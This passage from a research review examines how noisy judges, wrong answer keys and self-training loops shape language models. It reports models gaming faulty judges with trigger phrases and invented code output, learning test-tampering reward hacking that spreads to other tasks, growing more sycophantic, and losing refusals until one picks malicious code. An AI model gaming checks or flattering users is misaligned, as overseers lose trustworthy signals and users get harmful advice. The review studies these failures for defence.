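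The gap between clean and flipped pairs also narrowed from the first pass over the data to the second. One possible reason is that the network was memorizing the flipped labels. Another is that the researchers measured the second pass against the model from the end of the first, which reset all the margins to zero.

Their theory offers one explanation for the weak separation. Many preferences are only slight, and label noise brings them closer to even. If the better answer would win 60% of comparisons and 30% of labels are flipped, the losses are guaranteed to separate a clean pair from a flipped one only once the model's predicted preferences are within four percentage points of their final values.

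The noise still does harm when separation is weak. On the summary data, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to the human-approved summary in 56.8% of cases without added noise, 42.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 35.2% with 40% flipped. With 20% flipped, the win rate fell further, to 39.2%, after three passes over the data. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three.

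In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trained a small model to write positive movie reviews and flipped 40% of the preferences. After 1,000 steps, DPO's average score was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.99 on clean data. The methods based on the hinge and squared losses ended at 0.90 and 0.82, so the damage is not specific to DPO's logistic loss. These results don't show that extra weight on pairs the model gets wrong caused the damage, since that many wrong labels would also hurt a method that weighted every pair equally.

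### Why Long and Servedio's theorem does not settle the matter

Extra weight on a flipped pair need not reverse what the model learns. If one of 1,000 interchangeable pairs is flipped, training raises the margin m of the 999 clean pairs until their combined weight, 999 × σ(−m), equals the flipped pair's opposing weight, σ(m). This happens at a margin of 6.9, where the model assigns the right order a probability of 99.9%, so the flipped label has only stopped the model from becoming more certain.

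Liang and colleagues prove more generally that if the better answer would win with probability p and a fraction η of labels flip at random, DPO's best-fitting model predicts p + (1 − 2p)η. A leaf of a decision tree follows the same formula under random noise. The prediction stays on the same side of 50% as p while η is below one half, so a model that can score each kind of pair separately keeps every pair in the right order.

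The problem that Long and Servedio identified arises when different pairs have to share parameters. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies log-linear models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. One example is a network in which training changes only the last layer. The margin of a pair is then linear in the parameters, and swapping the pair's label reverses the sign of the difference between the two answers' features.

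That is the setting of Long and Servedio's theorem, with feature differences in place of examples. If the reference model has the same form, DPO would fail on a dataset made up of four kinds of pairs whose feature differences equal the theorem's four points. With 10% of labels flipped and γ below about 0.06, the best-fitting model would put two of the four kinds in the wrong order.

Full finetuning of a neural network also changes the features, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. The network may be able to give each kind of pair its own score, as Mansour and colleagues' decision trees did, but this does not prove that finetuning will succeed. Preference data often contain only one copy of each pair, and a large network can memorize a wrong label. Tang and colleagues note that when a model can satisfy every label, the logistic loss keeps pushing the margins toward infinity. A flipped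 pair's margin then becomes positive and its weight shrinks, much as a mislabeled example loses weight in AdaBoost once deep trees have fitted it.

Even in the log-linear case, one flipped label has a limited effect on each training step. Yang, Xu and Lai use the fact that the flip changes the pair's gradient by the same amount whatever the parameters are. The change is constant because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. At a margin of 3, the flip removes a correct push of 0.05 and adds a wrong one of 0.95. Under the exponential loss, the two pushes would add up to 20 at this margin, and their sum would keep growing with the margin.

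These results all concern noise that doesn't depend on what the answers contain. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to flips that happen more often in one direction, and proves that they have the same effect as random flips at the average rate. But in its noise model, the chance of a flip still depends only on the correct label. A judge that favors invented references makes its mistakes mostly on pairs where an answer contains them. If it mislabels more than half of those pairs, a DPO model that fits them well learns the wrong order.

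### What happens to the weights between rounds

AdaBoost carries its weights from one round to the next, but a DPO loop that makes the latest model the new reference resets them. Every margin returns to zero, so every pair starts again with a weight of 0.5, and the pairs themselves are usually new. A mistaken preference gains weight within a round, but it affects the next round only through the model it helped train, or if the judge makes the same mistake again.

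The margin also measures only how much the model's relative preference between two answers has changed since the round began. Suppose a model gives a false date with 99% probability, and a judge built from the same model ranks that date above the true one. The margin of this pair starts at zero, as it does for a correctly ordered pair, and becomes negative only if training on other pairs moves the model toward the true date. DPO therefore gives extra weight to labels that conflict with what the model is learning in the current round, and a mistake that the model and the judge share may never cause such a conflict.

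### One accepted answer in a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method that Rad and colleagues analyzed, favors surprising verdicts in a different way. An answer's normalized score within its group, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

With accept-or-reject verdicts, the size of the push depends only on how many answers the judge accepts. If it accepts one answer in a group of G, the average score is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The accepted answer's advantage is

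(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1).

If the judge accepts k of G answers, each accepted answer gets √((G − k)/k) and each rejected one gets −√(k/(G − k)). When the judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets 2.6 for G = 8 and 7.9 for G = 64.

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Push on each accepted answer | Push on each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
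| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

GRPO's advantages have the same form as AdaBoost's factors, apart from a sign. For a classifier with weighted error e, AdaBoost's exp(a) and exp(−a) equal √((1 − e)/e) and √(e/(1 − e)). GRPO applies the same two expressions to the accepted share k/G, with a minus sign on the second. In both methods, the smaller set has as much total influence as the larger one. However, AdaBoost's factors multiply a stored weight, while GRPO computes its advantages afresh for each group.

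The large push on a lone accepted answer helps when a model finally solves a hard problem, but it is just as large when the judge has accepted a wrong answer, which may be more common on hard prompts. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time on a prompt, and the judge accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is never right, 34% of groups of eight still contain at least one accepted answer, and training on those groups only teaches the model to prefer some wrong answers over others.

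These pushes add up if the judge always accepts the same wrong answer. If it instead accepts wrong answers at random, different groups favor different answers and the pushes cancel on average. A wrong answer that makes up 1% of the samples appears in about 8% of groups, nearly always as a single copy, so it gets the full push of 2.65 if the judge accepts it and rejects the rest. The push shrinks to 1.0 when the answer fills half the group and vanishes when it fills the whole group, but by then the model has already learned the error.

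### Worst-case training, focal loss and hard examples

Older methods apply the same idea to ordinary supervised learning. One minimizes conditional value at risk, the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. This is meant to protect small groups whose high losses an overall average would hide. Those examples get 1/α times their normal weight, and the others get none.

Wrong labels tend to have high losses once a model has learned the true pattern. If 5% of labels are wrong and training uses only the 5% of examples with the highest losses, nearly all the weight can fall on errors. If training uses the worst 20%, at most a quarter of the weight can. Rare errors have less influence here than in AdaBoost, because training on the worst fraction α of examples limits each one's weight to 1/α times normal. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and training uses the worst 5%, errors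 get at most 2% of the weight.

A small calculation shows the effect of outliers. Suppose 95 of 100 measurements equal 0 and five faulty ones equal 10, and we want the single number that minimizes the average squared error. The best choice is 0.5 if we average over all the data and 2.5 if we average over only the 20% of measurements with the largest errors. If we average over only the worst 5%, it is 5, halfway between the correct readings and the faulty ones.

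Worst-case training is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which guards against the least favorable data within a chosen range. Methods that share this name can treat suspect examples differently. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the framework in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* to make DPO more resistant to noise. *DPO-PRO* applies it to uncertainty about the preferences themselves and argues that earlier versions are often too conservative.

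Focal loss comes from object detection, where easy background regions vastly outnumber the objects. It multiplies the usual loss −ln p by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the labeled class and γ is usually 2. In a two-class problem, an example at a margin of +3 then has a gradient weight of about 0.0003, and one at −3 has a weight of 1.13. The ratio is about 3,600, or nine times AdaBoost's. No weight becomes very large, but the ratio is high because focal loss gives almost no weight to examples the model already gets right.

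Hard-example mining computes the loss for every example in a batch, then trains only on those with the largest losses and discards the rest. If a batch of 128 contains one wrong label and training keeps the 16 hardest examples, the wrong label's share can rise from 0.8% to 6.3%.

### Trusting the examples the model finds easy

Small-loss selection instead keeps the examples with low losses and discards the rest, on the theory that networks learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a loss that stays high suggests a wrong label. Liang and colleagues build this into their method and prove that when training minimizes the loss while also selecting which fraction of the pairs to keep, the best solution gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the smallest losses and 0 to the others.

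Signals of this kind are weak at detecting even random flips. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped 20% of 2,000 preference pairs and lowered the weight of pairs whose preferences seemed fragile. After one pass, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than clean ones on average, but most pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were clean.

Errors that the model itself produced are harder to filter out by loss, because their loss is often low. In ordinary finetuning, a false date that the model gives with a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.1, while a true date that it gives with a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, so small-loss selection keeps the false date and discards the true one. It would discard a harmful reply that the model gives once in 1,000 samples, which has a loss of 6.9. Small-loss selection can therefore remove errors that the model rarely makes on a given prompt, while keeping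 errors that affect few prompts but are the model's usual answer to them.

A judge's consistent mistakes cause the same reversal in preference data. Suppose a judge ranks the more confident answer first in 70% of the pairs where the hesitant one is right. A DPO model that fits these labels predicts the wrong order with 70% probability, so its loss is 0.36 on the wrongly labeled pairs and 1.20 on the correctly labeled ones. If the filter removes the 30% with the highest loss, only wrong labels remain for these pairs, and the next training pass reinforces the mistake.

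## Experiments on wrong answers that the judge accepts

Experiments published in 2026 found that a judge that keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer can ruin a model, hold back its progress or do no measurable harm. The judge's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Rad and colleagues had changed verdicts at random, whereas the experiments below used consistent mistakes. Some of these were exploitable errors, which the model can learn to trigger to earn reward.

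Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which each training step is a very short round.

### Mistakes added to a perfect judge

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added mistakes to a judge that was always right, so they could compare its verdicts with the truth at every step. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four answers to each.

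Some of the added mistakes were random. Others depended on the answer: the judge rejected right answers in a certain format, or accepted wrong ones that came close to the right number or contained a certain word. The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that each model solved on the first try after training.

| The judge's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
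| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. When the judge made random mistakes or consistently rejected right answers, accuracy mostly rose more slowly but ended near the level that a perfect judge would produce, a pattern Egashira and colleagues call delay. OLMo was a partial exception, ending 13.5 points lower when the judge rejected half of its right answers.

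Training plateaued because the judge accepted near misses. By about step 50, it accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. This left GRPO with little to learn from, since it learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. Even the earlier gains may reflect little improvement in arithmetic, because lowering the starting Qwen model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 alone raised its accuracy to 53.3%.

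The two words had very different effects because the models learned both the word and the behavior that went with it. The polite opening preceded ordinary, mostly correct working. With the programming language, the models wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output. In that case, the trained Qwen model solved only 4.0% of problems with 16 tries at each, down from 86.2% before training.

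A judge that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Youden's J, measured before training, would have been higher for the more harmful judge.

### Which rewarded behaviors grow

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured, before training, how often a behavior occurred and how strongly it was associated with correct answers. They call the second measure its conditional advantage. To calculate it, they gave each answer the normalized score that GRPO would compute from a perfect judge's verdicts. The conditional advantage of a phrase is the mean score of all answers that contain it, so it is positive if the phrase tends to accompany correct answers.

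They chose 51 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate OLMo model with a judge that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of correct answers | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
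| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase within correct working |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase within correct working |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative advantage became rarer and did no harm. Rare phrases with a positive advantage became more common because the model learned them together with correct answers, and accuracy then reached a plateau. The rarity of a behavior therefore protected the model only when the behavior went with wrong answers.

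The fading is surprising because the judge accepted every answer that contained the phrase. One possible explanation, which Egashira and colleagues did not test, is that the phrase's advantage shrinks as the model improves. At the start, an ordinary attempt passes about one time in five, so an answer with the phrase is about five times as likely to be approved. Once the model solves 90% of problems, it is only 1.1 times as likely. In groups of four answers, a phrase found in 13% of answers appears in 43% of groups, but one found in 5% appears in only 19%, so the rarer phrase may lose most of its advantage before it can spread.

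The same race would explain the results when the judge accepted the programming-language answers only some of the time. If it accepts them 80% of the time, they pass more often than ordinary attempts only until the accuracy of those attempts exceeds 80%. At that acceptance rate, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the judge's mistake.

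This changes how the selection ratio applies to exploitable errors. The ratio compares an error with good outputs, as if the model could produce a good output whenever it tried. On new problems, the model has to work out each answer, so the error competes with ordinary attempts, many of which fail. So even a judge that accepts every right answer can favor an exploitable error while the model's accuracy is low.

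The main pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never named the programming language during training and therefore was never rewarded for it. That model improved as it would have with a perfect judge.

Egashira and colleagues also let a perfect judge take over at regular intervals. When it did so at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued usually still improved, but later. Preventing collapse took a perfect judge at every second step. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded behavior and combined it with correct working. The faulty judge then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so only the perfect judge's verdicts still guided training.

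### Learning from the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key can do more harm than a lenient judge, because it rewards the false answer and also rejects the right one. But some earlier studies reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the data behind one such result, in which the keys were supposedly wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. They found that 16.4% of these keys were actually right, removed them, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

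The model ended 9.0 percentage points less accurate on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained with correct keys, and 8.5 and 10.0 points less accurate on two sets of competition problems. The average drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. A tenth of the errors thus caused about 15% of the full drop, so the harm was much less concentrated in a small share of errors than in Dietterich's AdaBoost experiment.

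Training on false answers was also easier. The model trained on false keys earned an average reward 149% higher than the model trained on correct keys, so it matched its keys about two and a half times as often. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop," in which the model earns reward for answers it already favors, so the reward does little to push it toward better ones. The average doesn't show how much more often the model gave any particular false answer.

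Training on false keys seems to have reduced the model's rare right answers the most. The trained model still did better than the starting model on the first try, but with several tries per problem it did worse by up to 6.1 points. This suggests that training had removed some alternative answers that the starting model could still find.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five larger models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

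### Tests that let wrong programs pass

Software tests often have a milder flaw, in that they accept some wrong programs as well as correct ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied this with 250 Python exercises from MBPP. Each exercise has about three tests in the original version and about 105 in an extended version. Zhang trained the same small models with one set of tests or the other, and registered the main predictions and success criteria in advance.

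Zhang counted an answer as falsely rewarded if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, such answers made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter of the 400 training steps and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The share was also flat for a Llama model and fell slightly for a DeepSeek model. Runs of 800 steps with the Llama and DeepSeek models showed no growth either, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of a few percentage points.

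The original tests raised the Qwen model's training reward by 8.37 points, but this barely affected its accuracy on new exercises. The model trained with the extended tests scored 0.20 points higher on those exercises, and the upper confidence limit on the difference was 0.75 points.

Some answers counted as falsely rewarded were actually correct, because the extended tests have defects of their own. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these answers from the Qwen runs and confirmed that 48% were wrong. The original tests therefore did reward real errors, but training did not increase their share of passing answers.

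The selection ratio explains this well. A correct program and a wrong one that passes the tests earn the same reward, so the ratio is 1. Their relative shares should therefore stay the same while training removes the errors that the tests catch. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. No single wrong program became dominant either. In the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong answers were different programs. A gap in the tests for one exercise does not help the model pass the others, unlike a phrase that the judge always accepts.

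Training still pushed the Qwen model toward errors in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted answer, because every accepted answer in those groups was wrong. Even if falsely rewarded answers stay a constant share of rewarded answers, they can become a larger share of all outputs if the judge accepts more answers. In the 800-step Llama runs, their share of all outputs rose by 0.16 percentage points per 100 steps according to one estimate, but the rise was not distinguishable from zero in another.

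### When the majority is the judge

Majority voting uses no answer key and rewards each answer that matches the model's most common one. This can entrench a common wrong answer, but the method often works well at first.

A wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving the false answer 15 three times and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 15, so the judge wrongly rewards three answers but correctly rejects the other five. In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite a run in which only 37% of the majority answers but 92% of the rewards were correct at the start.

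This advantage disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If all eight answers are 15, every reward is wrong, but the average reward has risen from 3/8 to 1. A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed this pattern when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, majority-vote training at first matched or beat training with correct answers, but accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Changing the training settings changed when the decline began but rarely prevented it, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Gupta and Joshi cite another majority-vote run in which accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

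He and colleagues prove that if the most common answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. Real updates only partly optimize the reward, but a step that fully optimized it would multiply the odds of the most common answer by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If that factor were 2 and a false answer started at 40% and the right one at 30%, four such steps would raise the false answer to 91% and lower the right one to 4%.

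They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence rather than the majority answer. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three problems. On the other 22, training only raised its confidence in the answer it already preferred.

The size of the training set affects whether this damage spreads. In runs of 600 steps, the model collapsed when trained on 512 or more problems but not on 128 or fewer. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the most common answer was wrong on all 32 and the model's answers had become more consistent, yet its accuracy on two separate benchmarks had improved. Wrong answers can therefore become entrenched on a few prompts while the model improves overall.

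Average accuracy can hide losses even on the training problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average first-try accuracy held steady or rose.

### Reward hacking inherited from another model

A model can also learn a bad habit from its training examples before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* for reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. They set arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by solving them or by tampering with the problem or its test.

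Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, and two of them, both from the Qwen family, learned to hack. They then finetuned the other six on 15,599 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these had passed by hacking.

All six models started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80% to 90%, and solved fewer puzzles properly as their hacking increased. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked in fewer than 20% of cases. When the researchers removed the few hacking examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero, so that model's hacking had depended on those examples.

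Here a rare error clearly grew into the usual behavior. The result also fits the race between exploitation and skill, since tampering works on every puzzle while an ordinary attempt passes only if the model solves the puzzle. But the race alone does not explain why tampering did not become usual in Llama-3.1-8B. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may be the reason.

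The proportion of hacking examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked only modestly when about 190 of 15,599 examples showed hacking, but its hacking rate reached about 80% when 100 of 2,000 did. The amount of training also differed, however. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with 10% hacking examples and likewise found that a model trained on the flawed reward soon exploited it.

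The cheating also spread to other tasks. Another model checked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions to HumanEval, a separate set of programming exercises, for code written just to fit the visible tests. Among the solutions that passed those tests, the share written this way rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it. The model cheated differently than it had in the puzzles, so it had learned more than a specific method of cheating.

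### Reconciling the results

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, exploitable ones can cause a plateau or collapse, and consistent mistakes that the model cannot exploit do gradual or limited damage. This explains much of the apparent conflict between studies in which reinforcement learning is robust to noise and studies in which noise is destructive.

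They place both Zhu and Kang's wrong keys and Zhang's leaky tests among the mistakes that a model cannot exploit. That label fits the wrong keys poorly, because the model earned more reward from them than from correct ones. It may be more useful to distinguish a behavior that earns false approval on many prompts from false answers that each work on only one. Tampering with a test works on every problem and can come to dominate a model's outputs. A model can also settle on a false answer to one problem, especially if the judge rejects the right answer, but that answer does not directly earn reward on other problems.

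Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can check whether answers are correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. This matters because Qwen models can respond unusually to rewards. In one experiment they cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model may have seen many of the problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

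The experiments also provide little evidence of how rare an exploitable error can be and still spread. The "rare" phrases in Egashira and colleagues' experiment appeared in about one answer in 20. Khalifa and colleagues' models began with a hacking rate near zero, which could mean one answer in 100 or one in 10,000.

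## Experiments on harmful behavior over repeated rounds

Researchers can check every answer in arithmetic and code, but harmful behavior is harder to score. Most studies of it compare a model before and after many rounds of training. In several of these studies, harmful replies became much more common. The loop may have selected harmful replies, or the model may have lost a habit, such as refusing, that had kept them rare.

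### Seven implanted traits

Roe and colleagues used small sets of examples to give models one of seven traits: sycophancy, reckless financial advice (which they call misalignment), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. They then repeatedly trained the models on their own outputs in three ways.

- **Finetuning on replies.** Each round finetuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the latest model's replies to requests for everyday advice.
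- **Finetuning on documents.** The procedure was the same, but the latest model wrote free-form texts instead of replies.
- **Preference training.** Each round used DPO, with the latest model's replies as the preferred answers and the initial model's as the rejected ones. It continued from the previous round's model instead of a fresh copy.

They averaged each trait score over 12 test questions and, as before, counted a lasting rise of at least 15 points out of 100 as amplification.

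With finetuning, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of the 270 document runs amplified a trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each round used only 30 documents, and the trait held steady or faded when each round used 50. Finetuning on replies was just as sensitive to the number of examples. Superstitious optimism grew when it had been implanted with 24 examples, but fell almost to zero by the sixth round when it had been implanted with 26. When each round used 250 or 1,000 replies, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, as the mathematics of plain copying predicts.

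To see whether the increases were reproducible, Roe and colleagues repeated earlier finetuning setups with new random seeds. In half of these runs they reused the model that already had the trait, and in the other half they implanted the trait again.

| Trait | Amplified, same seeded model | Amplified, trait implanted again |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
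| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 (25%) | 1 of 170 (0.6%) |

The last column understates how often amplification occurs when a model already has the trait. Roe and colleagues used the fewest examples that would implant each trait, and for hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40. With a new random seed, the same examples often failed to implant the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The 25% figure is more relevant for a tendency that is already present, though the rate varies widely between traits.

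When a trait did grow under finetuning, the model usually became less coherent. The most superstitiously optimistic model replied almost entirely in emojis, and a model that expressed hopelessness repeated apologies. Developers would notice such failures quickly. Sycophancy was an exception, because models that became more sycophantic stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

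### Why continued preference training was different

Under continued DPO, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Bliss and superstitious optimism rose strongly, to an extreme level in some runs, and misanthropy rose moderately. Misalignment, arguably the most worrying of the four traits tested this way, barely rose. The replies mostly stayed coherent, although their sentences became much shorter. All these runs used one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

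When each round started again from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large data set, and even then it stopped after the second round. Roe and colleagues also ran document finetuning, continuing from the previous model each round, and found no significant amplification. The growth therefore seems to require both continued training and a contrast between newer and older replies.

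That contrast favors a trait more strongly as the trait spreads, even though no judge looks at the replies. Suppose 5% of the initial model's replies show the trait and 20% of the latest model's do. In 19% of pairs, only the latest model's reply, which is the preferred one, shows it (0.20 × 0.95). In 4%, only the initial model's rejected reply does (0.80 × 0.05). Training therefore pushes toward the trait in nearly five times as many pairs as it pushes away. Once half of the latest model's replies show the trait, the ratio is 19 to 1.

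The same calculation gives a different result for a harmful reply that both models produce once in 1,000 samples. The reply appears equally often on the preferred and rejected sides, so the updates toward and away from it cancel on average. With at most 160 pairs per round, there is only a 15% chance that it appears among the preferred replies.

The study doesn't directly test whether a rare harmful output grows. In the finetuning runs, Roe and colleagues chose the number of examples so that the seeded models' trait scores would pass thresholds between 5 and 80. The DPO runs began with scores close to the initial model's, but 100 training pairs had already pushed those models toward the trait. If harmful replies scored 100 and all others scored 1, harmful replies that started at one in 1,000 would have to grow to about 15% of the total to pass the 15-point threshold.

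### Growth of an error or loss of a safeguard

Selection can amplify harmful replies only if they appear in the loop, where the judge can accept them. But a model can also become more harmful when its training contains no harmful replies. If the rounds after safety training contain only mathematics problems, no example calls for the refusals that safety training taught, and changes that help with mathematics can weaken refusal because both depend on the same parameters. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests has little room to improve, so almost any disturbance will lower its refusal rate.

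AdaBoost has some protection against this second kind of failure, because an example regains weight when later classifiers start to get it wrong. A self-alignment loop that never revisits harmful requests has no such correction. If its safeguards fade, it is because the loop lacks boosting's emphasis on mistakes, not because it emphasizes them too much.

### Refusals that decline during training on other tasks

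In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models with two self-improvement methods. In one, the model trains by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it generates, and in the other, it sets itself tasks and solves them. Neither method rewards safe behavior. The researchers measured how often the models refused 520 harmful requests kept out of training. The table shows the percentage refused before and after 500 steps of the mathematics method.

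| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2 | 72.1 |

The share of harmful requests that the Qwen model did not refuse rose from 1% to 30% while the model was practicing mathematics. The loop therefore contained no replies to harmful requests for a judge to accept. The rise is amplification in the sense that the share grew, but on a graph it could be mistaken for a rare error becoming common.

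The timing doesn't fit simple selection either. By step 200, the models' refusal rates had fallen by 15 to 20 percentage points, and the decline later leveled off. If each step had multiplied the odds of a non-refusal by the same factor, non-refusals would have increased slowly at first, and the Qwen model would still have refused about 96% of the requests then.

Liu and colleagues also identified a set of internal features in each model, less than 2% of the total, whose activity contributed to refusals. Switching these features off in the Llama model cut its refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. They then repeated the self-training with a penalty for changing the activity of the refusal features. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much at their tasks as they had without the penalty, so the improvement did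 not depend on refusing less. Adding a reward for safe replies also reduced the decline in refusals, but the models improved less at their tasks.

The experiment does not show why the safeguard weakened. It may have eroded as a side effect of unrelated changes, or training may have directly weakened it. A model gets no reward for declining to answer a mathematics problem, so it could learn to always attempt an answer, and that habit could spread to harmful requests. In that case, the loop would be selecting for willingness to answer rather than for harmful output. The penalty on changing the features would protect refusals either way.

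### Self-training on data with no harmful content

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that safety also fell in every model they tested that had learned from self-generated data. Other groups had already trained these models, some with a method called Absolute Zero, in which one model alternates between setting coding tasks and solving them. When the researchers ran this method for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, they found that it declined gradually. An agent that had taught itself to operate a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

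Shao and colleagues report that safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This is good evidence against direct selection of harmful outputs as the cause. The decline was also hard to reverse. After self-training, one 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model gave safe replies to 59.5% of harmful requests. A short round of safety training raised this only to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

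Another possible cause is greater competence. Several of the Absolute Zero models started from base models, which have not had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Such a model may sometimes pass a safety test because its reply is too confused to be useful. If self-training makes its replies clearer, more of them will count as harmful, even if the model refuses as often as before and self-training has not selected any harmful replies.

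Shao and colleagues also describe a case in which selection probably caused the increase in harmful behavior. An automatic search redesigned a coding agent's workflow over 20 iterations, judging it only by how well it solved programming exercises and leaving the language model unchanged. The best workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then chose among them. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If each attempt still had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), so picking a non-refusal whenever there was one would explain almost the whole drop. In one example, the choosing step picked working malicious code over a harmless simulation, apparently because the malicious code was more detailed.

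### Twenty rounds without outside correction

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed two self-improving systems for 20 rounds without human feedback or outside data. Both systems used agents built on Qwen3-8B. In the first, one agent wrote questions and another learned to answer them through reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory.

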